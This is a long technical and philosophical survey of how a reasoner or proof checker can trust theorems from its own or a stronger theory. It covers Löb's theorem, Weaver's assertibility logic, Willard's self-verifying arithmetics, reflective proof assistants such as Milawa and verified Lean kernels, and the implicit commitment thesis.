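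Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, objected that provability of every claim in the series is a very weak property. A small fragment of PA proves that even the inconsistent theory PA + 0 = 1 has it, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, as in Feferman's argument above. Artemov replies that a program based on this trick doesn't give a real consistency proof, whereas the one based on truth predicates does. The distinction is fair, but drawing it takes informal judgement. Artemov answers that choosing Con(PA) over Rosser's provable "consistency" sentence does too.

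Gadsby takes no side in this dispute but shows how much the formal part establishes. If a computer can check F(n) for each n, PA has a selector proof of the series F(0), F(1), F(2), ... exactly when it proves "if Con(PA), then for every n, F(n)". For the consistency of PA, this condition is the tautology "if Con(PA), then Con(PA)". The condition also explains why PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found independently in 2019. Grobner (2026) extends selector proofs of consistency to all sufficiently strong theories of the usual kind, and likewise notes that they do not yield Gödel's single sentence.

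Artemov concludes that the result removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves, but it does not remove the barrier M faces. Selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, and M needs soundness for A, which goes beyond consistency unless A is a universal sentence. Dan Willard's approach instead uses weak arithmetics that prove a single sentence stating their own consistency.

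Soundness also has a selector proof. For each n, a program writes out a PA proof of "if n codes a proof of A, then A". To use this program with the original display, M would need the n that codes the prover's proof, and anyone with that number can read the proof. The program for "if Prov(A, N), then A" is more useful because its input is a length that fits easily on the display.

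## Logics and arithmetics redesigned to affirm their own soundness

Artemov leaves PA as it is and changes what counts as a proof of consistency. Other logicians have changed the theory or the logic instead. Löb's theorem needs a sentence like L and the derivability conditions D1, D2 and D3, and it is a problem for M only because M tries to infer A from Prov(A). Weaver lets M act without inferring A. Dan Willard drops part of arithmetic, and Ahrenbach drops the counterpart of D3 in logics of knowledge and belief.

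### A predicate for what M may assert

Weaver adds a predicate □ to M's language, where □A means "A is assertible", that is, there is a perfect rational justification for asserting A. In mathematics, such a justification is a proof in the informal sense, a completely convincing argument rather than a derivation from a fixed list of axioms. The predicate also applies to sentences that contain □.

The logic is intuitionistic, so the meanings of "or" and "if" are based on proofs. To prove "A or B", one must be able to prove A or prove B. To prove "if A, then B", one needs a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. "A or not A" is therefore not a general law. Weaver keeps it for ordinary arithmetical sentences but not for sentences that contain □.

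There are six axioms for □:

1. □(A or B) if and only if □A or □B.
2. □(A and B) if and only if □A and □B.
3. If □A(n) for some n, then □(for some n, A(n)).
4. □(for every n, A(n)) if and only if, for every n, □A(n).
5. If □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
6. If A, then □A.

Weaver calls the last axiom capture. PA does not in general prove the corresponding sentence "if φ, then Prov(φ)". Weaver defends capture by reading "if" intuitionistically and arguing that anyone who has a proof of A can recognise it as a proof, and so has a proof that A is provable. Weaver's *Truth and the liar paradox* (2011) notes that this assumption is fairly weak, because it doesn't also require the ability to recognise everything that is not a proof.

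However, "B or not B" is an axiom for the unsettled lemma B, so Capture lets M prove "□B or □(not B)" even if nobody knows how to prove either one. For arithmetical sentences, □ seems to behave more like "is true" than like "has a justification".

Weaver leaves out the converse of capture, "if □A, then A", which is called release. Weaver's *Intuitionism and the liar paradox* (2010) points out that release as an axiom would imply that every proof is sound, including proofs that use release. Release still looks harmless, because carrying out a proof that A has a proof should produce a proof of A. But according to Weaver's *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025), we cannot adopt it as long as we admit that there could be a rationally compelling proof of a falsehood.

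Löb's theorem leads to the same conclusion. Capture gives D1 and D3 for □, and axiom 5 is D2. The twelve-line proof therefore works with □ in place of Prov, and the system can prove "if □A, then A" only when it already proves A. So Weaver's system is still subject to Löb's theorem and omits release.

### A sentence equivalent to "this is not assertible"

Let R be a sentence that the system proves equivalent to "not □R". M can reason as follows:

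- Suppose R. Then not □R. But capture gives □R, which is a contradiction. So not R.
- By capture, □(not R).
- If □R were also true, R and not R would both be assertible, and so would 0 = 1.

The argument stops here. M has refuted R, and therefore "not □R", but in intuitionistic logic this does not prove □R. The last line would refute □R if □(0 = 1) were absurd, but M can't show this without release.

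With release, M could go from □R to R, which it has refuted. So it would prove "not □R", which is equivalent to R, and the system would be inconsistent. Adding "□R or not □R" would be almost as bad, because M could then prove □(0 = 1), which says that 0 = 1 is assertible. If □R, then □(0 = 1). If not □R, there is a contradiction, which implies everything, including □(0 = 1).

### The proof that every theorem is assertible

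Let S be PA or a stronger theory in the language of arithmetic. Weaver's system S□ has the axioms of S, the six axioms for □, and induction for formulas that contain □. It also has a "jump axiom", which states that all the other axioms are assertible. Capture gives □φ for any single axiom φ, but M needs one sentence that covers all of the infinitely many axioms.

S□ can now prove that every sentence with a proof in S□ is assertible:

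- The jump axiom makes all the other axioms assertible, and capture makes the jump axiom itself assertible.
- If a line B follows from earlier lines A and A → B, and these are assertible, then B is assertible by axiom 5. Axiom 4 deals with lines that begin with "for every n".
- By induction on the number of lines, every line of the proof is assertible, including the last.

This is the usual soundness argument, with "assertible" in place of "true". In PA, M could make it only for proofs of limited complexity.

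S□ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. By Feferman's argument, S□ proves that, for every n, it has a proof of "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S□". Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and by axiom 4 the general statement Con(S□) is assertible too. This doesn't contradict Gödel's second theorem, since S□ proves □Con(S□) but not Con(S□).

### Is "A is assertible" enough to act on?

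Suppose M and the prover both use S□. M infers from the display that A has a proof in S□, and so infers □A, but it cannot then infer A. Weaver therefore adds a "box rule" to M's instructions, which says that □A allows any action that A would allow.

The box rule handles all the cases that were a problem for M. PA proves that for every Goodstein sequence there is a proof that it reaches 0, so M can prove that each of these individual statements is assertible. By axiom 4, the general statement that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 is assertible too, and M may act on it even though PA cannot prove it. From "A or Prov(A)" M gets "□A or □A", and so □A. Before the prover starts on lemma B, M can prove that whichever answer appears will be assertible, which the reflection rule did not allow.

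The box rule is also safer than ignoring every "Prov", which led M to act on a falsehood. Axiom 5 works in only one direction, so M cannot infer □(A → B) from "if □A, then □B".

But the axioms alone give no reason to think that assertible sentences are true. The axioms would all hold even if every sentence were assertible, so S□ cannot prove that 0 = 1 is not assertible. The reassurance comes from Weaver's proof, outside S□, that if S is sound and A is a false arithmetical sentence, then S□ does not prove A, □A, □□A or A with any larger number of boxes in front.

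Weaver's proof uses growing collections F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on of sentences that count as false. F₀ contains every false arithmetical sentence but no sentence of the form □A. □A enters one stage after A. A conditional enters if, at that stage or an earlier one, its second part is in the collection and its first part is not. Weaver shows that no axiom of S□ enters any collection, and that the rules of the logic never lead from sentences outside the collections to one inside. If A is a false arithmetical sentence, then A is in F₀, □A is in F₁ and □□A is in F₂, so S□ proves none of them. Capture (if A, then □A) never enters, because □A never enters before A does. Release (if □A, then A) fails at F₀, which contains 0 = 1 but not □(0 = 1) and therefore contains "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1".

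The theorem requires S to be sound, not just consistent. If S is PA⁺, which has the false axiom that PA proves 0 = 1, then S□ proves □(0 = 1). A machine with the box rule would then do anything.

So if S is sound, □A is enough for M to act when A is an arithmetical sentence. M can't prove this, and its designers have to rely on their own belief that S is sound, as they did when they let M act on Prov(A). Weaver allows that a compelling proof of a falsehood is possible, but this is no more a reason against acting on □A than against acting on a proof of A. The new policy improves on the earlier one because a single rule now covers disjunctions and statements about every n.

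Successors are still harder to trust than peers. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the second machine prove theorems but not act. For successors that do act, Weaver introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for each i. Machine i may act if it proves that the action leads to "the goal is achieved" with κᵢ boxes in front. The first machine can show that the second acts only when it has proved this with κ₂ boxes. The existence of that proof adds one more box, for a total of κ₁, so the first machine may start the second.

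Fallenstein's κ could stand for any natural number, but no natural numbers satisfy all of Weaver's equations, because the numbers would have to decrease forever. Any finite set of the equations can be true together, so adding them does not make a consistent theory inconsistent. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and only assumes that the theorems about S□ carry over to it.

Weaver's *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) adds predicates for truth and meaningfulness and proves the combined system consistent.

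### An arithmetic that does not prove that products exist

A theory can have an axiom stating that the theory, including the axiom itself, is consistent. If the theory includes PA, such an axiom makes it inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem. Willard looked for theories weak enough to remain consistent with such an axiom.

The basic example in Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, is called IS(PA). Its main ingredients are:

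- axioms for subtraction, division and a few other operations whose results are never larger than the numbers they start from;
- an axiom that any two numbers have a sum;
- for each universal sentence φ, the axiom "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ";
- an axiom that IS(PA), including this axiom, has no tableau proof of 0 = 1.

IS(PA) can express "x times y is z" using division. It proves every universal theorem of PA written this way, such as the theorem that no positive square is twice another square. But it does not prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

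In other ways IS(PA) is stronger than PA. If φ is 0 = 1, the third kind of axiom states that PA is consistent. If M used IS(PA) and the prover used PA, M could accept any universal sentence on the display. But the interesting case is again when the prover uses M's own theory.

The consistency axiom is about tableau proofs. A tableau proof of φ starts from "not φ" and breaks it and the axioms into simpler parts, branching where there are alternatives, until every branch contains a contradiction. Tableau proofs yield the same theorems as ordinary proofs but can be enormously longer, because one cannot prove a lemma once and then reuse it.

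Willard proves that IS(PA) is consistent, provided that PA is consistent and its universal theorems are true. In outline:

- Suppose IS(PA) is inconsistent, and let y be the smallest number that codes a tableau proof of 0 = 1 in it.
- The consistency axiom is then false, but it goes wrong only for y and larger numbers. The other axioms are true.
- The proof coded by y can introduce larger numbers only by adding numbers it already has. Each addition takes up several symbols, so the proof is too short to reach a number as large as y.
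- For the numbers that the proof does reach, the consistency axiom is correct. One can therefore follow a branch on which everything is correct for these numbers, and such a branch contains no contradiction.
- But every branch of a tableau proof contains a contradiction. So y does not exist.

The third step would not work with multiplication. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) compares repeated doubling with repeated squaring. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2,048, which has 12 binary digits, while ten squarings give 2^1024, which has 1,025. With squaring, a short proof can reach numbers larger than its own code, where the consistency axiom might be false. Willard also showed that IS(PA) becomes inconsistent if one adds the axiom that products always exist and updates the consistency axiom to match.

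A theory without multiplication can still form sentences like L. The consistency axiom refers to itself, and Willard shows that such weak theories can still prove a Gödel sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. He also shows that the three derivability conditions together would still give Gödel's second theorem, so one of them must fail. D2 is the obvious candidate, because combining tableau proofs of φ and φ → ψ can give a proof of ψ that is more than exponentially longer, and IS(PA) may be unable to prove that there is a number large enough to code it.

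The law of excluded middle causes trouble here too, for a different reason than in Weaver's system. "φ or not φ" is already a theorem of tableau logic. If a proof may also use it as an axiom at any point, the proof can split into a branch with φ and a branch with "not φ". This can shorten proofs by letting them use φ as a lemma. Willard found that the theory becomes inconsistent if its consistency axiom covers these shorter proofs. Allowing the axiom "φ or not φ" only for sentences whose quantifiers all have upper bounds avoids the inconsistency.

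The limits are stricter for ordinary proofs. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, Willard (2011) credits Pudlák and Solovay with showing that no consistent theory can prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it includes the usual laws of addition and multiplication and proves that every number has a successor. Willard's theory ISREF(PA) does affirm its own consistency for ordinary proofs, but it cannot prove that every number has a successor.

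These theories affirm their consistency through an axiom designed for the purpose. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov 2019) gives a more natural example, whose consistency statement also covers ordinary proofs. The theory proves that each particular finite set built up from the empty set exists, but any finite number of its axioms hold in some finite structure.

### What M gains and what it loses

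Suppose M and the prover both use IS(PA). M knows that their shared theory is consistent, but in general it can't infer from this that the universal sentences the prover proves are true. That inference does work in the sequence that Christiano and Fallenstein found, where a reasoner using one theory can accept the next theory's universal sentences from consistency alone. Willard proves that no consistent theory of IS(PA)'s kind has the soundness schema for all universal sentences, even if it doesn't prove that sums exist.

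A stronger version of IS(PA) replaces the consistency axiom with a limited form of soundness. What M can conclude from the display then depends on A:

- If A has the form "there is an n such that C(n)", where a computer can check C, M can conclude A. PA could not do this.
- If A has the form "for every n, C(n)", M can conclude that C(n) holds for every n up to x, as long as there is a number larger than a certain fixed power of x.

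M can prove that this condition holds for any particular x, so it can derive C(n) for any specific n, but it cannot derive A. Proofs of C(n) for specific n may be enough if the action depends only on what happens in the next trillion steps, but not if the action requires A itself.

In exchange, M gives up much of ordinary mathematics. It can no longer prove that every number has a square, so it can't freely use arguments that build large numbers out of smaller ones. Willard (2018) points out in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* that for each fixed k, the theory proves that numbers below 2^k have products. The theory has no short proof that a number as large as 2^(2^100) exists, but Willard argues that practical problems don't require one.

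Willard also admits that tableau proofs are inefficient and that the theory assumes its own consistency instead of deriving it. The assumption seems less serious for M, which already trusts its theory and only wants to use that trust. The inefficiency matters more, because M has to read and write proofs.

### Agents that do not always know what they know

Ahrenbach looks for logics of knowledge and belief that remain consistent when agents can think about sentences like L. Some of the usual logics don't include the counterpart of D3, "if I know φ, then I know that I know it", as an axiom. In S5, the most common logic of knowledge, it follows from the axioms that whatever I know is true and that if I don't know something, I know that I don't.

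One solution is to drop the axiom that knowledge is true, or the axiom that beliefs are never contradictory. Like PA, the agent could then affirm the truth of particular things it has established, but not of its conclusions in general. Ahrenbach doesn't want to call something knowledge if it might be false, and thinks a logic allowing contradictory beliefs would describe how people think rather than how they should.

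Ahrenbach's two replacements give up D3 instead, for both knowledge and belief. An agent may believe φ without believing that it believes φ. To keep some connection between belief and knowledge, each replacement adds a weaker condition:

- **Reasonable belief.** If the agent believes φ, it does not believe that it doesn't know φ.
- **Supported belief.** If the agent believes φ, it does not know that it doesn't know φ.

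The second condition is weaker, because in both logics an agent believes whatever it knows.

Giving up D3 is quite plausible for people, who often haven't considered whether they believe something, but it is harder to defend for M. If "M believes φ" means that φ has a proof from M's axioms, then D3 is a fact about proofs, and PA can prove it. Choosing a different logic of belief doesn't change that.

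A more serious problem is that the knowledge part of both logics is still inconsistent with reflective sentences. Let N be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know N":

- Suppose the agent knows N. Then N is true, because knowledge is true. So the agent does not know N, which is a contradiction.
- So the agent does not know N. This is equivalent to N, so N is a theorem.
- The agent knows every theorem, so it knows N, which is again a contradiction.

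This argument needs only the axiom that knowledge is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem, both of which Ahrenbach keeps. It doesn't use D3. Ahrenbach's proof that the logics are safe covers only belief. It shows that the proof of Löb's theorem fails in these logics, but not that one can add reflective sentences without a contradiction.

This argument does not apply to the belief part, because that part has no axiom that beliefs are true. Without that axiom, however, M cannot infer A from "the prover believes A". M could infer A from "the prover knows A", but once the language contains N, the logic that allows this inference proves every sentence.

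## Proof assistants that accept results from verified checkers

Willard and Ahrenbach changed the rules of arithmetic or logic. Proof assistants, which are programs that help people write formal proofs and then check them, mostly keep the ordinary rules. A small part of the program, called the kernel, must check every theorem. Fully written-out proofs can be enormous, so designers have had to decide when a kernel may rely on another program's answer.

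### Proving a program correct once

One method is computational reflection. We prove once that whenever a certain program returns yes on an input, a stated claim about that input is true. After that, we run the program on each input instead of writing a new proof.

For a small example, take formulas built from letters using only ↔ ("if and only if"), such as (p ↔ q) ↔ (q ↔ p). A formula is a tautology if it is true whatever truth values its letters have. With thirty letters, a full truth table has over a billion rows. A much faster program counts how often each letter occurs and answers yes if every count is even. Here is why a yes is always right:

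- Fix the truth values of the letters. The formula is then true exactly when an even number of its letter occurrences are false.
- This is clear for a single letter, which has no false occurrences if it is true and one if it is false.
- X ↔ Y is true when X and Y have the same truth value. If the rule holds for X and Y, their numbers of false occurrences are then both even or both odd, so the total is even. Otherwise the total is odd.
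- If every letter occurs an even number of times, the false letters together have an even number of occurrences. So the formula is true.

PA can carry out this argument by induction. M can then replace the letters with arithmetical sentences. For any particular formula, PA proves that the resulting sentence holds exactly when the formula is true for the matching truth values. This proof takes a few steps for each ↔. So M can run the count and infer the sentence.

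Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the counting program doesn't satisfy D1, which would require it to accept every theorem of PA. It accepts very few. PA can also define truth for these formulas, since their truth can be calculated once the letters have values. For a program that accepts every correct PA proof, the corresponding guarantee is the whole soundness schema, which PA cannot prove. M can therefore use computational reflection for particular methods that the prover uses, but not for everything the prover might do.

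### A checker that hands over to a stronger one

The Milawa proof assistant applies the idea to entire proof checkers. Its kernel starts with a simple checker, Level 1, which accepts only proofs written out in basic rules. A command called "switch" replaces the current checker with a new one (Davis and Myreen, 2015, *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*).

Level 2 adds 26 rules, including one that goes from "A or B" to "B or A" in a single step. At Level 1, this takes the axiom "not A or A" and a rule that combines it with "A or B". The later levels add more powerful methods, and Level 11 can apply sequences of proof-finding procedures as one step.

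Before the kernel switches, the current checker must accept a proof of the "fidelity claim" for the new one. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the claim is:

for every x and φ, if the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ, then there is a p that the Level 1 checker accepts as a proof of φ.

The claim is only that one kind of provability implies another, not that φ is true, so Löb's theorem does not prevent us from proving the claim. Davis's summary on the website Kookamara is that we trust the first checker, which has verified the second, so we can trust the second, and so on along the chain.

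Once the new checker accepts a proof of φ, Milawa's logic can prove that φ has a Level 1 proof. The kernel then records φ itself as a theorem, which is the step M could not take. Its programmers built it to do this, much as if they had given it the reflection rule.

As with that rule, the step is safe only if a proof really exists whenever the logic proves that one does. If such a kernel used a logic like PA⁺, which proves that every sentence has a proof, it could switch to a checker that accepts everything.

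Davis and Myreen therefore proved the soundness of Milawa's logic in HOL4, a proof assistant with a stronger logic. They also verified the kernel and Jitawa, the Lisp system that runs it, down to the machine code. Their final theorem is that the kernel, running on Jitawa, either stops with an error message or prints only true formulas as theorems.

They still had to trust several things without proof:

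- HOL4, and the software and hardware that ran it;
- the match between their model of the processor and real processors;
- the operating system and a small unverified program that starts Jitawa;
- their definitions, including the definition of truth for Milawa's formulas.

Milawa gains a great deal of speed in return. Davis and Myreen built the same moderately difficult proof for each level:

| Checker | Size of the proof, in millions of Lisp pairs | Time to check it, in seconds |
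|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Construction failed after using 25 GB of memory | – |
| Level 2 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| Level 6 | 426 | 2,737 |
| Level 11 | 27 | 163 |

The proof of Level 2's fidelity claim takes up 1.7 GB, and the initial run through all the switches takes five days on Jitawa. Every level proves the same theorems as Level 1, so no checker has to be weaker than the one before it. The switches could continue forever without using up any ranks, because each fidelity claim only compares the new checker with Level 1.

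### HOL Light and changes of strength

HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL), which can quantify over functions as well as individual objects. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), used a related proof assistant to verify a model of its own kernel, which has only about 400 lines of code. Since HOL cannot prove its own consistency, Harrison changed the strength of the logic on one side or the other:

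- HOL with an extra axiom about large sets proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

Both proofs build a model in which each type corresponds to a set. HOL starts with a type of truth values and a type of individuals, and for any two types it has a type of functions from one to the other. The axiom of infinity makes the set of individuals infinite. The functions from individuals to truth values then form a larger infinite set, the functions from that set to truth values form a still larger one, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any set is large enough to hold all of these sets. The extra axiom supplies one, and ordinary set theory proves that such a set exists. Without the axiom of infinity, the model needs only one individual, so every type is finite and the whole model fits inside the natural numbers.

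The second result is useful even though mathematicians need infinite sets, because Harrison was mainly worried about programming mistakes. Almost all the known mistakes in HOL kernels involved renaming variables, where a careless substitution can turn a function that always gives the same value into one that returns its input. Such a mistake leads to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity.

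A bug in HOL Light could have let through a false proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison thought it unlikely that an unnoticed bug would happen to show up in this proof, and pointed out that another proof assistant, Isabelle, could recheck it. I find the second reason for trusting the proof more convincing.

 The recheck matters because Isabelle's kernel works quite differently and is unlikely to contain the same mistake.

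Harrison's proof left out HOL's rules for making definitions and was about a hand-made model of the code. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added these rules in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* and connected the proof to a verified implementation of the kernel.

These proofs show that whatever HOL proves is true in a certain model. To conclude φ itself, M also needs to know that φ means the same in the model as outside it. In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar showed how to derive "if HOL proves φ, then φ" in HOL4, assuming that a sufficiently large set exists. A reasoner that uses this result has a stronger theory than the HOL prover it trusts, as with the ranked theories. Fallenstein and Kumar also adapted parametric polymorphism to HOL, using an infinite hierarchy of such set-existence assumptions.

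### Lean's verified checkers

Many mathematicians use the proof assistant Lean, and AI systems now write large proofs in it. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a checker for Lean written in Lean itself, so that Lean can also prove theorems about the checker. The checker took about 30% longer than the official kernel to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Carneiro's larger aim was to prove that the checker follows Lean's rules, and that these rules are consistent if a suitable set theory is consistent.

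Carneiro did not expect to find a proof in Lean that the Lean4Lean checker always finishes. Such a proof would probably imply that Lean is sound, which by Gödel's theorem cannot be proved in Lean if Lean is consistent. Lean4Lean therefore stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions. This limit can make it reject a correct proof, but cannot make it accept a wrong one.

By 2026 Carneiro had proved parts of the kernel correct, according to the published version of *Lean4Lean*, and the work had exposed a soundness bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel did not check part of a certain kind of definition. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean4Lean had the same bug because Carneiro had copied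 that part of the official program and the consistency proof did not yet cover it. An older version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug.

Since October 2026, Lean has included a checker called con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes it as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, which assumes that this set theory is consistent. Any such proof in Lean about a checker that covers all of Lean's logic needs an assumption of this kind, since otherwise Lean would prove its own consistency.

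Bresolin and Mamino (2026) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean proves exactly the same sentences about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers as ZFC plus the axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals (sizes of sets too large for ZFC to prove that they exist). A reasoner that used this extended set theory would be in M's position if it learned only that Lean had proved such a sentence φ.

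Con-leche doesn't remove this difficulty. It reads the whole proof, and its verification makes it safer to infer Prov(A) from "the checker accepted A". That inference failed in July, though it was never the step M lacked. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians and programmers turned to con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

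### Demanding a proof with every change

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, questions whether proofs are worth keeping, since a kernel can check each step as it happens and then discard it. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and in the Collatz case nanoda also missed the error. This is a good argument when the kernel belongs to the person relying on the result. It is weaker when the result comes from someone else's machine, as M's does, because a discarded proof leaves M with only the display.

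*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes that self-modifying systems should require a proof with every change. A proposer, which may be a person or a language model, submits a change together with a proof that it meets a stated policy. A small trusted program, the gate, checks the proof and accepts or rejects the change, so nobody has to trust the proposer or ask which theory it uses.

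Amin's main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rule for applying functions can be changed while it is running. Each change must be a conservative extension, which roughly means that programs that already worked keep their results. The gate uses Lean's kernel to do the checking. It accepts a change that lets a number be used as a function that multiplies it by its arguments, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It refuses a change that doubles every numerical result, because no proof of conservativeness exists.

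This lets a builder rely on a proof of one particular property instead of trusting the successor in general. The successor can be arbitrarily clever, as long as someone can find the proof. The gate's own policy can also change, but only through another gate one level up, so changing it raises the question of what justifies the higher gate. Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection among the open problems.

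The protection also covers only what the policy rules out. Since (2 3 4) had no value before the change, a change that gave it the value 25 would apparently be conservative too.

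## A mathematician who accepts arithmetic: the philosophical case for trusting its theorems

Amin's gate accepts nothing without a proof, but people are usually less strict. Suppose a mathematician who accepts PA hears from a competent colleague that PA proves A. She will normally believe A without asking for the proof. By Löb's theorem, she can prove in PA that "if Prov(A), then A" only if she can also prove A in PA. So if her belief is justified, the justification must come from something other than a PA proof of that conditional.

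One argument for trusting PA's theorems is that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so whatever it proves is true. The argument is good, but it needs induction for a truth predicate that PA lacks. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, points out that anyone who argues this way has explicitly accepted PA's soundness as a consequence of PA plus a theory of truth. We would then have to ask what justifies the theory of truth. Several philosophers have instead looked for the justification in accepting PA itself.

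### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

In 1946 Gödel remarked that thinking about a formal system leads to new axioms "exactly as evident and justified" as the old ones. Feferman wrote in 1962 that a reflection principle expresses "a certain trust" in a system of axioms. He later wrote that anyone who accepts the system ought to accept the principle "on the same fundamental grounds". Walter Dean named this idea the implicit commitment thesis. In *Reflection in the Mathematical Sciences*, Horsten states it as the claim that anyone justified in believing a theory ought to accept reflection principles for it, and needs no further reasons to do so.

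The thesis explains why it would be odd for the mathematician to assert every axiom of PA, hear that PA proves A, and reply that A might still be false. But Horsten notes that the thesis is also puzzling, because the soundness schema does not follow from PA, and we normally need new reasons to believe something that doesn't follow from what we already believe.

Brauer tries to resolve the puzzle by appealing to mathematical certainty, which means having no mathematical grounds for doubt. Suppose the mathematician is certain of PA's axioms but not of "if Prov(A), then A". Then there is a mathematically plausible situation in which A has a proof from the axioms but is false. Since A follows from the axioms, one of them must also be false in that situation. But she is certain of the axioms, so the situation is not plausible, and she has no grounds for doubting the conditional.

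This is convincing if Prov(A) means that A has a real, finite proof, but it fails in the structures with extra elements mentioned earlier, where Prov(A) can hold without one. Brauer rules such cases out by requiring the mathematician to recognise that Prov expresses provability. She therefore relies on an understanding of "finite proof" that PA's axioms don't fully capture. That seems fine for a person, but M has only the axioms.

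### Mathematicians who stop at a theory

Dean objects that some coherent views of mathematics give reasons to accept a particular theory and nothing beyond it. He calls such a theory epistemically stable, and has two main examples:

- **Finitism.** On William Tait's analysis, someone who accepts only finitary reasoning accepts primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA and without quantifiers.
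- **Isaacson's view of PA.** Daniel Isaacson holds that PA proves exactly those arithmetical truths that we can recognise just by understanding the natural numbers. Con(PA) is also true, but to see this we need further concepts, such as that of a set of numbers.

Dean also points out that reflection principles are often equivalent to forms of transfinite induction. For PA, the uniform reflection schema is equivalent to induction up to ε₀, and someone who accepts PA may see no reason to accept induction that far. Horsten answers that one of two equivalent statements can be more evident than the other, and that mathematics has many such pairs.

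Finitism is the easier of Dean's examples to answer. The language of primitive recursive arithmetic has no quantifiers, so a finitist cannot state "there is a proof of φ" in it. Brauer adds that the finitist accepts each finitary principle separately but has no description of the whole theory that she could recognise as a list of what she accepts, and that only someone outside finitism can identify its limits.

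Isaacson's view is harder to answer. Brauer concedes that it refutes the fully general thesis, and defends a slightly weaker one. But Isaacson's view gives the mathematician no reason to reject A. She understood her colleague's report, so she already has the concept of a proof in PA, which Isaacson says goes beyond arithmetic. Isaacson also agrees that reflection principles for PA are true. His view implies only that her grounds for A are not purely arithmetical, which anyone who accepts Löb's theorem should expect.

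### Three accounts of what she is committed to

In *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, Nicolai and Piazza reconcile the thesis with views like these by dividing the commitment into two parts. Everyone who accepts a theory must accept some minimal claims about its soundness, for example that its axioms are true. Whether they must also accept the soundness schema depends on why they accept the theory.

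The minimal part is very weak. Suppose we add to PA a truth predicate for arithmetical sentences, the usual clauses for "not", "and" and "for every", and the statement that all of PA's axioms are true. The resulting theory proves no new arithmetical sentences. Proving that PA's theorems are also true requires induction on the length of proofs, applied to a formula that contains the truth predicate. So the minimal part alone does not let the mathematician infer A from Prov(A). She can make that inference if, for instance, she accepts PA because she thinks induction holds for every property she understands, including truth.

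Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A theory of implicit commitment*, try to derive the whole uniform schema from two principles. Invariance states that if a simple argument shows that a new list of axioms proves nothing that the old list did not, then the new list brings no new commitments. Reflection states that if a simple argument shows that φ(n) is one of my axioms for every n, then I am committed to "for every n, φ(n)". A "simple argument" is a proof in elementary arithmetic. The derivation for PA goes as follows:

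- For any numbers y and n, PA proves "if y codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". The reason is the same as for a prover that displays the number coding its proof.
- Add all these sentences to PA's axioms. Elementary arithmetic proves that the new list has the same theorems as PA, so by Invariance it brings no new commitments.
- Every sentence of the form "if y codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)" is now an axiom. By Reflection, anyone who accepts PA is committed to the general statement, "for every y and n, if y codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)".

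The general statement is the uniform schema for φ. Neither principle gives any real increase in strength without the other.

Horsten objects that Reflection needs a justification of its own. If PA allowed this step, the derivation would be a proof of PA's soundness schema in PA. The objection seems right to me only as far as it goes: 

it shows that Reflection goes beyond PA, which any route to the schema must do, but not that Reflection is unreasonable. Still, the principle is less modest than it looks. It applies only when every instance is an axiom, but Invariance lets one turn theorems into axioms first. The two together therefore allow much the same step, from "every instance has a proof" to the general statement, that PA could not take with the Goodstein sequences. Łełyk and Nicolai avoid a contradiction because their principles describe the commitments of a theory with a decidable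 list of axioms, and the commitments themselves do not come as such a list. The operation applies once and does not repeat.

Cezary Cieśliński's account adds a predicate for "believable". Roughly, every theorem of PA is believable, whatever follows from believable sentences by modus ponens is believable, and a general statement is believable once one has proved that all its instances are. The sentences "if y codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)" are all theorems of PA, so the uniform schema is believable.

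As with Weaver's □, the conclusion is that the schema is believable, not the schema itself. The mathematician then steps outside the formal theory and accepts the schema, because she has a reason to accept it and no reason against it. *Reflecting on believability* argues that the formal results favour this account over its main competitors, but that the account fails in one of its aims, which was to support the view that truth is an epistemically undemanding notion.

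### Taking a colleague's word

So far the question has been how she gets from Prov(A) to A. She also needs a reason to believe Prov(A), and her only reason is her colleague's word.

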